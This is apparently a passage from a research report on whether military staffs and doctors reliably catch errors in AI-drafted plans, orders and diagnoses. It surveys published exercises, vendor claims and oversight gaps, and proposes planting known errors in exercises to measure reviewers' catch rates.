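A headquarters staff could do better than the participants, who worked alone. Several sections read an order, and the battalions read it again. Officers can also ask a colleague or the planner, and they often have more than ten seconds. But a headquarters' own procedures can discourage checking. Kahn and colleagues point out that rules that direct staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants could cause harm even if no individual is biased. They suggest team-based experiments to test this.

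### Doctors with a faulty language model

A medical trial comes closer to staff work than any of the military experiments, because the participants read a language model's answers to complex problems. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors in Pakistan each had 75 minutes to work through six written cases. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o) as well as their usual reference sources.

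Half the doctors, chosen at random, received the model's recommendations unchanged. The other half received recommendations into which the researchers had inserted serious errors for three of the six cases. Three physicians who did not know which group each doctor was in scored the answers on the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps. This scoring is more like grading a staff estimate than classifying an aircraft as friend or enemy.

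Doctors with sound recommendations scored 84.9% on average, and those with the faulty set scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with the sound recommendations and 76.1% with the faulty set.

These averages understate the effect of the faulty recommendations, because three of the second group's six recommendations were sound. If both groups did equally well on those three cases, the second group would have scored about 23 points lower on the other three. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT. The errors couldn't affect the rest, so the loss was probably larger among those who consulted it.

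All the doctors had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. The trial had no comparison group of untrained doctors, so it can't show whether the course reduced the damage. But the doctors still made many errors after this training, which is a reason to doubt that teaching officers about AI will solve the problem, as the West Point result might suggest. The officers in the Fort Leavenworth wargame had two hours of training.

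The trial also had no group that worked without AI, so it shows that faulty advice was worse than sound advice, but not that it was worse than no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* includes that comparison. In its simulated diagnostic exercise with 223 healthcare professionals, wrong AI recommendations reduced accuracy below its level without AI.

GPT-4o is now an old model, but its age matters less than usual here because the researchers wrote the errors themselves and tested how doctors responded to them. A better model would make fewer mistakes of its own, and doctors might also trust it more.

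A diagnosis is much shorter than an operations order, and the doctors had an average of twelve and a half minutes for each case. They could also form a view before looking at the recommendation, or not look at it at all, whereas an officer checking a machine draft has to read it.

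## How much of the record is public, and how far can it be trusted?

The researchers who tested the doctors in Pakistan had inserted the errors themselves, so they knew which errors there were to find. Few organisers of military events could have known this about their own material. For each event, the table lists who published the account, any comparison group, and any public count of errors, catches and misses.

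| Event | Account published by | Comparison group | Public count of draft errors | Public count of catches and misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GIDE 9, 2024 | Its director; Breaking Defense | A team without AI | No | No |
| GIDE 13 and 14, 2025 | Reporters | None reported | No | No |
| Space Command summit | The command | None reported | No | No |
| COA-GPT laboratory test, 2024 | Its developers | Older AI methods and a human expert | No, game scores only | No |
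| Project Convergence Capstone 6, 2026 | The Army; reporters | None reported | No | No |
| Scarlet Dragon, since 2020 | Probasco; the Pentagon; Army Times | The targeting cell of 2003 | No | No |
| DASH-1, 2025 | The Air Force | The same operators without the tools | No | No |
| DASH-2, 2025 | The Pentagon; reporters | Crews without the tools | Share of valid options, one tool | No |
| DASH-3, 2025 | The Air Force; reporters | Operators without the tools | Share of viable options, best tool | No |
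| MASH and DASH, 2026 | The Air Force; DefenseScoop | Work without the tools | No | No |
| 3rd Brigade at Fort Polk, 2026 | Three of its captains; its commander | None | Kinds of error only | No |
| 41st Field Artillery Brigade, 2025 | Its commander and two co-authors | Its officers' own plans | Kinds of fault only | No |
| Army War College games, 2025 | Wilcox with Metcalf and with Pfaff | None reported | Single examples | No |
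| Fort Leavenworth, the 75% result | Weist and colleagues | None | No | No |
| Fort Leavenworth, November 2025 | Williams and colleagues | Groups without AI, for speed | No | Kinds of correction only |
| Fort Leavenworth, mission analysis | Weist and Kepley | 14 students | Match with the students' briefing | No |
| Fort Leavenworth, AI as corps headquarters | Weist | Earlier years, for length | No | No |
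| Fort Leavenworth, reading the enemy's plan | Noll and McConnell | The students' own view | No | No |
| Marine Command and Staff College, 2024–2025 | Chapa and Cantu | None reported | No | No |
| Expeditionary Warfare School elective | Aich | None | No | No |
| School of Advanced Warfighting, 2023 | Jensen and Tadross | None reported | No | No |
| NIPRGPT, CamoGPT, GenAI.mil | Officials; reporters | None | No | No |
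| West Point experiment, 2025 | Kahn and colleagues | Members of the public | Wrong advice set by the researchers | Switches to a wrong answer |
| Israeli experiments | Shereshevsky and colleagues | Human intelligence officers | Not reported | No |
| Australian experiment, 2024 | Dobos and colleagues | Clips without labels | Wrong labels set by the researchers | Effect on decisions |
| War college survey, 2023 | Lushenko | Varied descriptions of AI | Not applicable | Not applicable |
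| Doctors in Pakistan | The trial's researchers | Doctors with sound advice | Errors set by the researchers | Effect on scores |

A "no" means no figure appears to be public, though the organisers may well have one. At DASH-2, for instance, the Department of War reported that a research unit had collected data on operators' performance and workload.

More than half the events included some kind of comparison, mostly of speed, volume or the finished product. Some of these comparisons were less well controlled than they appear. In the mission analysis experiment at Fort Leavenworth, for example, the students who worked in the traditional way still had "minimal AI support", according to Small Wars Journal (2026). There is no public count of both the errors that reviewers caught and the errors they missed in military estimates, plans and orders.

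### Who writes the accounts

Most accounts of AI in staff work come from people with a reason to want the exercise or trial to go well. Programme directors need money and users for the next round. Their public statements mostly announce progress, a format that suits reporting a speed-up but not a table of failures.

Statements that people make against their own interest deserve extra weight, as when a general says that some of the software's plans were not viable, or the director of the DASH experiments says that no tool is ready for planning staffs. Such admissions are good evidence that errors occur, but weaker evidence about how well people check the drafts, because people can only admit to the errors they know about.

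Officers who describe their own unit have seen the drafts, which hardly anyone else has, but they are judging their colleagues. A captain who wrote that the section chiefs had missed a third of the errors would be criticising people they work with every day. Officers whose brigade tried AI and gave up also have less reason to write an article than those whose brigade did well. So the published accounts probably overrepresent successes, even if every one is honest.

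Teachers at the staff colleges are in a similar position, since they often assess courses they designed. They may also depend on a company for their data. Chapa and Cantu, writing in War on the Rocks, relied on one for their record of how much students used the tool.

Reporters have less at stake, and some have been critical. Mitchell (2026), in *Where AI is — and isn’t — accelerating military missions today*, reports that early results have in some cases fallen short of the hype. But reporters depend on interviews and invitations, and can't check orders they aren't allowed to see.

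The CSIS report, *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*, and the GIDE interview are not two independent opinions, because Strohmeyer co-wrote the first and gave the second. Strohmeyer directed GIDE as a colonel and appears in the report as a director at Scale AI, whose planning assistant GIDE had used. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office, which ran the GIDE series, paid for the report, in which Jensen and Strohmeyer recommend more experiments, more computing power and more AI education for officers. The report discloses the funding and the job, and nothing suggests that either influenced Strohmeyer's account of GIDE 9, which was fairly cautious.

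### Scale AI's 36%

Companies have the most obvious vested interest, and Scale AI's figure for the Thunderforge project shows how hard their published claims can be to check. The Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, chose Scale AI to lead the project in March 2025. According to Breaking Defense's *AI for war plans* (2025), the project aimed to speed up large-scale planning, starting at Indo-Pacific Command and European Command. DefenseScoop (2025) lists its components as Scale AI's applications, a software platform from Anduril and language models from Microsoft.

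The 36% figure appears in *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, Scale AI's sponsored page on Defense One's website. Scale AI promises to cut "strategic and operational planning time" by 36% and offers an eBook with results from Thunderforge to readers who submit their name, employer and rank.

*Media Monitor* (2026), a news summary, reports a narrower result: planning teams completed mission analysis 36% faster, and their output was as good as or better than that of control groups. It attributes the 36% figure to independent testing by an unnamed "leading defense research organization".

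Mission analysis is only one step of planning, so a 36% saving there does not by itself cut total planning time by 36%. On the US Army handbook's generic timeline, mission analysis takes 4 hours 48 minutes of a staff's 16 hours. Cutting that by 36% saves about 1 hour 44 minutes, or 11% of the total. If "36% faster" instead means that the teams worked at 1.36 times the usual speed, they save about 1 hour 16 minutes, or 8%. Large commands plan over much longer periods and may divide the time differently, and the tools may speed up other steps too.

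The figure is otherwise quite believable. One might expect a saving of about a third if people still read, discuss and correct the output. The Air Force's speed-ups ran from seven to 400 times, partly because some compared a machine's response time with the time people take to think. A test with control groups and a measure of quality would also be better than most of the events in the table.

That makes the missing details more frustrating. A reader would want to know how many teams took part, who judged the quality, and whether the judges knew which teams had AI. It would also help to know what else the testers measured, because a company can choose which result to put in the headline. As at GIDE 9, a reader can't tell from the quality of the finished product whether it came from good drafting or good checking.

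No official evaluation of Thunderforge appears to be public. In 2025, Bob Stephenson, Indo-Pacific Command's director of requirements and resources, told Defense One, "We've run one exercise," and said the command was about to begin the next phase. He was speaking on the sidelines of a summit that Scale AI had organised.

Scale AI's *The Agentic Coalition*, a paper for European governments published in July 2026, describes AI agents as "already proven" in American pilot projects. Elsewhere it describes the planning systems as still under development and testing, and it leaves operational evidence to later papers. Both descriptions could be true of different parts of the work, but a buyer can't check the first until that evidence appears.

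The paper is better on what a good evaluation needs. It warns that a system can steer officers' judgement even when its answers aren't wrong, for example by distracting them from something important. It also recommends recording users' corrections and overrides as they work, so that developers can learn from them. If the Thunderforge teams do this, a record already exists of at least the errors that officers noticed.

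Another sponsored page appears to misreport a usage figure. Google Public Sector's *Defense leaders scale agents for mission advantage* reports that GenAI.mil has 1.7 million daily users, but in September 2026 a Pentagon official gave the same number as the total who had ever used the platform. Use may have grown since then, but the daily figure is unlikely to have risen to exactly the old total.

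### Ordinary reasons for saying little

Secrecy is one reason for the gaps, and often a good one. Real plans are classified, and so are many of the networks on which staffs write them. A list of the errors a headquarters tends to miss would also help an enemy work out which false reports were most likely to go undetected.

Classification can't fully explain the lack of published error counts. The DASH experiments used unclassified data, and the AI tools at Fort Polk ran on an unclassified network. In both cases, someone could presumably have published the counts without revealing a war plan, perhaps by removing details of weapons and units.

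Some organisers also had little need for a formal report. The GIDE series was meant to run every 90 days, and Breaking Defense (2025) reports that the programmers at DASH-2 had two weeks to build their tools, so the emphasis was on speed. The general who described the errors there was confident that later versions would make fewer. The director of the series told Breaking Defense (2026) that the DASH-3 tools were meant to evolve into small components of a larger command system. Programmers who are about to rewrite a tool need to hear about its faults right away, and a report published six months later would describe a version that no longer exists.

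This is a better reason to withhold the software's error rate than the reviewers' error rate. The software may change within a month, but the officers, their training and their habits change more slowly. If a staff missed half the errors in one version's drafts, that would still be useful to know when the next version arrived.

Other findings stay in unpublished after-action reports, which units write to learn from an exercise. Officers are more likely to admit that they missed something when only colleagues will read it, so they might be less honest if every report were published. But while the reports stay private, other headquarters can't learn from them, and outsiders can't tell whether a unit found no missed errors or never looked for them.

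### What official auditors could add

Three official bodies could check these accounts. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) could do so for Congress, the Pentagon's inspector general investigates from inside, and the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation judges whether systems work in realistic conditions with the people who will use them. The operational test office is probably best placed to measure how well people review AI drafts, since it already evaluates systems with their users.

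GAO's report on joint command and control was about how the projects were managed, and it recommended a framework for measuring progress. Such a framework could include the rate at which people catch errors, but it could also cover only milestones and spending.

An experiment or prototype may also never reach formal operational testing, and testers may classify any report they write. The lack of a public audit is therefore weak evidence either way, because the programme may have passed a classified audit, failed one, or never had one.

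### A review of 240 testing practices

The most thorough public study of how armed forces test such systems comes from outside government. In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) collected 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mostly American, British and NATO. They asked whether these practices would work for agentic AI, meaning systems that pursue a goal through many steps, use other software and remember what they did earlier.

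Richard and colleagues found eight assumptions behind the practices and argue that agentic systems weaken all of them. One is that a test result stays valid until somebody changes the software, but a system with a memory can behave differently after a month of use even though its version number is the same.

Another of the eight is that a human operator can supervise the system effectively. Richard and colleagues give two reasons to doubt this, but they do not assess whether existing methods could establish it. First, supervision depends on the operator and the system together, so measuring it takes experiments with human participants, and the documents they reviewed don't include methods for these. Second, supervision depends on how consistent the system is, because nobody can judge whether an officer trusts it too much without knowing how often it is wrong.

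Both reasons are fair, and Richard and colleagues name supervision as a priority for future research. They hadn't overlooked it, since human-machine teaming was one of the eight subjects under which they gathered practices. But their large study of military testing covers the machine in detail and leaves out the supervision that armed forces rely on to catch its mistakes.

Richard and colleagues imagine a system that keeps proposing new tasks for units, with officers approving nearly all of them. They warn that approvals become more common when the system improves, but also when approving becomes routine. Suppose an officer approves 98 of 100 proposals. If only two were wrong and the officer rejected both, the review was perfect. If ten were wrong, the officer caught at most two and approved at least eight. Richard and colleagues want organisations to record what operators reject and why.

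Another scenario has three AI agents working on supply, strikes and intelligence collection for the same plan. Each produces a sound answer, but they assume different timelines and troop positions. Human staff sections might have discovered the mismatch while coordinating with each other. If software does the coordination, the staff loses that informal check, possibly without anyone realising.

Richard and colleagues ran no tests of their own, so their scenarios are invented and their conclusions come mostly from reasoning. They interviewed about a dozen experts, found through personal contacts. They stress that they could see only public documents, which tend to describe formal procedures better than testers' actual practice, and that classified programmes may already have solved some of the problems. They used language models to search the literature and organise the data. Like the armed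 forces, they say they reviewed and verified the models' output.

### Agent Network

On 25 June 2026, before these questions had been answered, the Pentagon launched Agent Network, a set of AI agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options within seconds. According to MeriTalk, its uses include operational planning as well as targeting, so it will presumably produce some of the staff work that officers now have to check.

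The Department of War's launch announcement, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, assures readers that the agents do not select or strike targets on their own and that commanders make every decision. It also says the system will undergo "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" throughout its development and use. The Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, promised faster access to better information, with human judgement at the centre of every targeting decision.

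These commitments are stronger than a reminder on a chatbot's screen to double-check everything. Continued testing in use also addresses one objection in the review of testing practices, that old results go out of date. Getting options faster could help review if commanders spend the time they gain on questioning them. The announcement doesn't specify whether the testing will cover the commander's check as well as the software, and a system could pass every software test even if its users approved whatever it offered.

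Some of the doubts come from inside the Pentagon. In Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026), a defence official who works on intelligence security, though not on Agent Network, described great enthusiasm for agents but said that keeping track of how every agent is performing is a major challenge. Illia Pashkov, a technology company founder, told the outlet that agents can compress weeks of an analyst's work into an afternoon, but he worried about a confident agent with no logbook and no human responsible for the decision.

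The article also cites Vishal Sikka, a former head of the software company SAP, who argued in July 2025 that some tasks are too complex for language models to do without hallucinating. This objection is weaker than the official's concern about keeping track of agents, because Sikka's limit applies to the computing a model does for each word or word fragment, and agents can take many steps and hand calculations to other programs. The official's concern becomes more serious as agents get better, because people will use more of them.

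Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, worry about the Pentagon's ability to evaluate what it buys. They support much of its recent push to adopt AI and call the removal of old barriers long overdue. But they note that a Pentagon board can now waive some testing requirements, and that the department's strategy calls for adopting leading AI models within 30 days of release. A presidential memorandum from June made AI reliability a priority but gave no office the responsibility or funding for it. The Pentagon also missed its July deadline for demonstrating its priority projects, which include Agent Network, and had not reported on their status by mid-August.

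If a new model has to reach users within 30 days, any study of how officers check its drafts must be finished in that time or done after release. The projects may have missed their deadlines because somebody was testing them, so the delays are not necessarily bad for safety.

### AI in the Iran campaign

American forces had used AI in a war by then. Kane and Chaudhry report that Central Command used Anthropic's Claude through the Maven Smart System to generate and rank roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 campaign against Iran. The campaign reached 13,000 strikes in 38 days.

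A pace of 1,000 targets in a day, or one every 86 seconds, doesn't by itself show whether the review was good or bad. The time available for each target depends on how many people were checking. With 20 people on duty around the clock, each target would get about 29 minutes of one person's time. At the Army's goal of 1,000 decisions an hour, the same 20 people would have 72 seconds for each decision. Neither the number of reviewers nor the number of proposed targets they rejected appears to be public.

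AI also helped with work closer to ordinary staff planning. Vincent (2026), in *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators*, reports that during the war technical experts worked beside the staff of Transportation Command, which moves American forces and their supplies, and built dozens of prototype apps. This arrangement, which GIDE also used, gets known faults fixed quickly, but it probably left little time to test each app formally.

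Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September warned that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI (Oliverio 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Months earlier, Defense One's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots* had found "scant evidence" that the Pentagon was monitoring how AI affected its users. A former senior military official who had worked on AI in combat told the outlet that, given the urgency, "maybe that hasn't been put in place". The official also said that commanders run through their prepared target lists after about two weeks of any war and start to demand more. That is when a machine's suggestions are most welcome and reviewers are probably most tired.

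An official at Anthropic, which makes Claude, told Defense One that the company had not validated the model for compiling target lists and could not see how the military was using it. Because of Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, its statements need the same care as the Pentagon's. But companies rarely volunteer that they have not tested a product for something a customer is doing with it.

The critics have no figure for the share of errors that reviewers catch either. The former official said "maybe", and there could have been monitoring that wasn't visible. Kane and Chaudhry also cite a benchmark on which leading models gave false answers to between 27% and 85% of short factual questions. That benchmark dates from 2025 and tests what models recall from memory, so it is a poor guide to how a newer model performs when given intelligence reports.

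Congress could ask for the missing figures. *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) proposes questions for lawmakers to ask the Pentagon about AI in targeting and the protection of civilians. Answers about targeting would not necessarily cover orders and estimates, but the same committees could ask about those too.

The public may be learning less than before. Vincent (2026) reports in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that after the Pentagon renamed its AI office and redesigned the office's website, experts urged it to share as much with the public as it had before.

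## How could an exercise measure whether review works?

Exercise organisers could produce the missing figures by putting known errors into some drafts and counting how many the reviewers find. Engineers have tested inspectors this way for decades. In 1970 the programmer Gerald Weinberg proposed hiding errors in software to see whether testers found them. He took the idea from SAGE, an American air-defence system that showed radar operators artificial aircraft to keep them alert and to measure how well they were watching.

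The US Air Force has also tested the people who look for cracks in its aircraft. Singh (2014), in *NDE reliability and probability of detection (POD) evolution and paradigm shift*, singles out a programme that Lockheed Georgia ran for the Air Force, nicknamed "Have Cracks – Will Travel". According to a handbook on AFGROW, a website for engineers who study such cracks, the only way to demonstrate what an inspection can find is to inspect structures whose cracks are already known. This produces a curve showing the chance of detection for each size of crack. The equivalent for staff work would be the share of errors that reviewers catch, measured for each kind and severity of error.

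No public study appears to have planted errors in a military plan or order and counted how many a staff caught. The closest published test, in which the Naval Research Laboratory took part, involved doctors' messages to patients. Medical Economics reports that 20 primary care doctors edited 18 AI-drafted replies, four of which contained serious errors, such as overlooking signs of a possible blood clot. At least 65% of the doctors missed each error, and between 35% and 45% sent the faulty replies unedited. The researchers judged each doctor by whether the edits had removed the error before the message was "sent", according to PCMedProject's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. An exercise could judge military staff by the same standard.

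Review can also work well. *For the record*, a survey of software that turns doctors' speech into notes, cites a study in which human review cut clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. A headquarters can't assume that its own review will produce either result.

### Planting the errors

The control team of an exercise writes the scenario in advance, so it can prepare some drafts then too. It would have an AI tool and a human planner each write an annex for the same operation, and ask specialists who aren't taking part to correct both. The corrected copies would serve as the answer key. The team would then plant errors in further copies.

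*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), a test of AI systems that review scientific papers, has a layout that would suit this. Each paper exists in one clean copy and three copies with four errors each. The errors are of four types at three levels (subtle, clear and blatant), and every combination of type and level appears exactly once. With four errors typical of orders, the layout might look like this:

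| Copy | Wrong unit | Wrong time | Invented control measure | Missing task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Subtle | Clear | Blatant | Subtle |
| B | Clear | Blatant | Subtle | Clear |
| C | Blatant | Subtle | Clear | Blatant |
| D | None | None | None | None |

Spreading the 12 errors over three copies keeps each copy realistic. The clean copy and the correct items in the other copies show how often reviewers change something that was right. Levels of subtlety can be compared only within one type of error, as *Auditing AI peer reviewers* points out. For example, a subtle wrong time may be harder to find than a subtle wrong unit.

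A subtle error, such as one wrong digit in a battalion's number, can still be serious. The control team should therefore record separately how much harm each error could do and how hard it is to spot. It should also record which check (reading, comparing or recomputing) ought to reveal the error.

### Mixing human and machine drafts

Each reviewer would receive a copy at random, without being told whether a person or a machine wrote it. Reviewers probably couldn't tell. In one study reviewed in *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), 63 university lecturers correctly identified 57% of AI texts and 64% of human ones, when guessing would have scored about 50%.

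An Army-funded experiment mixed drafts in this way long before language models could write orders. In *Decision Aids for Adversarial Planning in Military Operations*, Kott, Budd and colleagues (2016) describe a test of CADET, a program that expanded a brigade's course of action into a synchronization matrix. This is a table of what each part of the force does in each period. They took five matrices that staffs had written by hand in earlier exercises and had CADET produce five for the same operations. A retired officer lightly edited CADET's matrices. They then made a disguised copy of all ten, standardizing the terms and correcting the spelling in the human matrices and adding typical human spelling mistakes and inconsistent abbreviations to CADET's.

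Nine officers each graded four of the resulting 20 packages on a scale from 1 to 10, without knowing how they were made. CADET's plans averaged 4.2 and the human plans 4.4, with a standard deviation of about 2. Kott and colleagues concluded that CADET saved a great deal of time without any loss of quality. But with only 36 grades, the margin of error on the 0.2-point difference is about 1.3 points either way, so one set of plans could have been a full point better without the test detecting it.

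Style may have affected the scores more than authorship did. Human-written matrices averaged 3.9 in their original style, and the published averages imply about 5 for copies with the same content that had been tidied to disguise who wrote them. Chance could explain the difference, but it is still a good reason to put all the drafts in an exercise into the same format.

The CADET experiment measured how good the plans were, not how well people reviewed them, and the officers often disagreed about the same plan. Counting planted errors depends less on opinion, because the scorer only has to check whether each error, such as a wrong time, is still in the draft after review.

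Hiding the author also prevents the exercise from measuring automation bias, because reviewers can't defer to a machine if they don't know that one wrote the draft. To measure it, the control team could tell reviewers, at random, either that an AI wrote the draft or that an officer did. Kahn and colleagues did much the same with their aircraft advice.

### Scoring and timing

The scorers would compare each reviewer's final version with the answer key. Like the assessors at GIDE 9, they should not know where a draft came from. They also need rules, set in advance, for scoring a reviewer who notices an error but corrects it wrongly, such as by replacing one wrong time with another. Two people should score each copy separately, and the organisers should publish how often the two scorers agreed.

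The exercise should also log how long each review took. Richard and colleagues cite studies of people supervising remote vehicles and other machines, in which the time available often predicted performance better than experience alone did. Without the log, readers couldn't tell whether a catch rate of 80% took four hours of review or ten minutes.

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, argues that nobody should report the time an AI tool saves without also reporting the errors that get through review. Dividing the time saved by the number of extra errors gives a break-even repair time per error. Suppose that working from machine drafts instead of human drafts saves a staff four hours per order, counting review time, but lets through an average of half an error more. The tool is then worth using if an escaped error takes less than eight hours to fix. This is a sensible way to judge errors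 like a misnumbered annex, but not errors that could get soldiers killed.

### Taking the errors out again

The control team has to remove every planted error before an order reaches anyone who will act on it. Troops in training drive at night and fire live ammunition, so a false boundary could kill someone even in an exercise. The team would issue the order from the clean master copy, after adding any genuine corrections the reviewers had made. A program could search the final version for every planted error, and a named officer would sign that none was left. Someone would also have to check briefing slides and messages that the staff wrote from the faulty copies.

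*Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes similar tests, called reliance drills, for any organisation whose staff rely on AI, and compares them to the fake scam emails that companies send to test their employees. For military command posts, the paper recommends running them only in a dedicated training environment. *Human review*, guidance from the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, suggests "mystery shopping", which means using deliberately misleading information to test whether human review of AI decisions is meaningful.

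The US Army has found that such tests can spread beyond the people they were meant for. In 2014 a commander sent fewer than 100 people a fake warning about their retirement accounts. Defense One's *Out-of-control Army phishing test results in new guidelines* (2014) reports that many of them forwarded it to warn colleagues, and that it reached thousands of people in several government agencies. The Pentagon took 13 days to confirm that the Army was responsible, according to Nextgov's *It Took Feds 13 Days to Unravel a TSP Cyber Hoax* (2014). A larger test in 2008 sent more than 10,000 people a fake offer of free theme park tickets. Its organisers had not told the Army office they were imitating, according to Bradner's *Phishing E-mail To MWR Patrons Turns Out To Be Army Exercise* (2008).

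In 2014 the fake message spread because people were trying to help. A conscientious officer who finds a planted error might likewise radio a warning to every battalion, so the exercise needs someone on duty who can confirm within minutes that the error was planted.

### What a perfect score proves

If reviewers have a 90% chance of catching each error, and catching one doesn't affect the chance of catching another, they will catch all ten errors in an order about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). Nearly two in three such orders would go out with at least one error. To have a 90% chance of removing all ten, reviewers would have to catch each one about 99% of the time.

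In practice, misses tend to cluster, because a tired reviewer is more likely to miss several. If reviewers catch every error on half the nights and 80% of errors on the other half, their average is still 90%. They would clear all ten errors from 55% of orders, but on the bad nights an average of two errors per order would get through.

Even if reviewers catch all 30 planted errors in a test, their true miss rate could be nearly 10%. With a miss rate of 9.5%, they would catch all 30 about 5% of the time (0.905³⁰), so the test can't rule that rate out at 95% confidence. If reviewers catch all k planted errors, the 95% upper limit on their miss rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/k). Lijo uses the same formula to work out how many faultless AI drafts someone must check before they can safely stop.

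| Planted errors, all caught | Highest miss rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 6 | 39% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

AFGROW's handbook describes a similar calculation for cracks of a single size, and NASA has used that calculation to qualify the companies that do its inspections. The first row of the table matters because 30 errors split evenly among five kinds would give only six of each. Reviewers could catch all six missing tasks and still overlook more than a third of such errors in the long run. The services would have to pool results from many exercises to get a reliable figure for each kind. Giving the same six errors to more officers would help less, because it would mostly show how hard those six were to catch.

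A small test is much better at revealing poor review than at confirming good review. If a staff caught only 10 of 30 errors, its true catch rate would probably lie between 17% and 53%, and even the top of that range is low enough to act on.

### Estimating the errors nobody planted

Reviewers will also find errors that the control team didn't plant and the specialists missed. The control team can use the planted errors to estimate how many of these remain. If reviewers caught 15 of 20 planted errors, they found 75%. If they also found nine genuine errors, and genuine errors were as hard to spot as planted ones, there were about 12 genuine errors in all (9 / 0.75) and about three remain.

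Two reviewers working separately can estimate how many errors are in the orders a staff writes during the exercise, even though those orders have no planted errors and no answer key. Suppose one reviewer finds 12 errors, the other finds 10, and six are on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the errors that the first one found. If the second reviewer also found half of all the errors, the total is twice 10, or 20. In general, the estimate is the two counts multiplied and then divided by the overlap, here 12 × 10 / 6 = 20. The reviewers found 16 different errors between them, so about four remain.

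| | Second reviewer found it | Second reviewer missed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reviewer found it | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| First reviewer missed it | 4 | About 4 | About 8 |
| Total | 10 | About 10 | About 20 |

The method is called capture–recapture, and biologists use it to count animals. As *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) explains, they tag the animals they catch, release them, and see how many of the next catch have tags. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) lists the three numbers the method requires: the errors found only by the first inspector, only by the second, and by both. Two officers who mark up the same shared document would lose this information, so they need separate copies and must not compare notes until both have finished.

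The two officers also have to check the same things. If one checks only the timings and the other only the map references, their lists will hardly overlap, and the formula will greatly overestimate the number of hidden errors.

Shared blind spots have the opposite effect and make the estimate too low, because reviewers who find the same easy errors look more thorough than they are. Suppose an order contains 20 easy errors, which each reviewer finds 80% of the time, and 20 hard ones, which each finds 10% of the time. On average, each reviewer finds 18 errors, including 13 that both find, nearly all of them easy. The formula gives a total of about 25. The reviewers have found 23 between them, so they would conclude that about two remain, when there are 17.

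*How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) found a blind spot of this kind among AI reviewers. Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best single system caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions. Comparing the systems' lists could not have revealed those seven, and Litvak knew about them only from having removed the information. Two officers could also share a blind spot for omitted tasks.

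Programmers have used capture–recapture on software inspections since 1992. A decade later, *Capture recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues) found that researchers had mostly evaluated the method and that experience in applying it was still needed. *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections* (Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam) reports that real inspections don't fully meet the method's assumptions, so it underestimates how many faults remain. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* (Briand, El Emam and colleagues) found that no version was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors.

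With two reviewers, the estimate can also change a lot if one more or one fewer error is found by both. If the overlap had been five instead of six, the estimate would have been 24 errors, with seven still hidden. With an overlap of seven, it would have been about 17, with two hidden. Thelin, Petersson and Runeson therefore recommend giving a range instead of a single number (*Confidence intervals for capture-recapture estimations in software inspections*, 2002).

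An exercise with planted errors can test the formula, because the control team knows how many errors it planted. Suppose two reviewers find 15 and 12 of the planted errors, with 10 in common. The formula gives an estimated total of 18. If the control team planted 24, the estimate is a quarter too low, and the staff should expect its estimate of genuine errors to be too low by a similar proportion.

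### Alert reviewers, artificial errors and lost time

Reviewers who expect planted errors will probably look harder than usual. Lijo tested the effect of expectations in an experiment with an AI system as the reviewer. When the system underestimated the error rate by a factor of ten, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it had the true rate. Officers may be less affected by their expectations than the system was.

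The control team can reduce this effect by telling staffs only that some drafts during the year may contain planted errors, and by keeping the errors few. It can also check the time logs against usual review times. If officers spend 40 minutes on an annex in the exercise but usually spend ten, the catch rate applies to a 40-minute review. People can miss things even after a warning. Defense One mentions an extreme case in which up to 60% of employees clicked on a fake scam email after being told when it would come and what it would contain.

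If the tests became routine, the extra alertness would be a benefit, as it was for SAGE's radar operators. Hunter and colleagues warn that people may overreact and start rejecting good advice, but this would show up in how they handle the clean copies.

Artificial errors may also be easier to spot than real ones. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) had people rate 50 contradictions that a language model had inserted into scientific papers. The raters judged that 34% did not fit the surrounding sentences and 8% were obviously written by AI. A reviewer could notice such a passage without knowing what was wrong with it.

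The best remedy is to reuse real errors, starting with the kinds the captains listed at Fort Polk. Where the team has to invent errors, it can follow *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), which altered AI-written plans to include missing steps and errors that could plausibly come from misreading the task. Before the exercise, an officer who hasn't seen the answer key could try to tell the planted errors from real ones. If that officer does much better than chance, the planted errors need more work.

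If reviewers were more alert than usual during the exercise, or the errors were easier to spot, the catch rate would be higher than in real staff work. A staff that still missed a third of the errors would therefore have a real problem, but catching 95% would be weaker evidence that review works.

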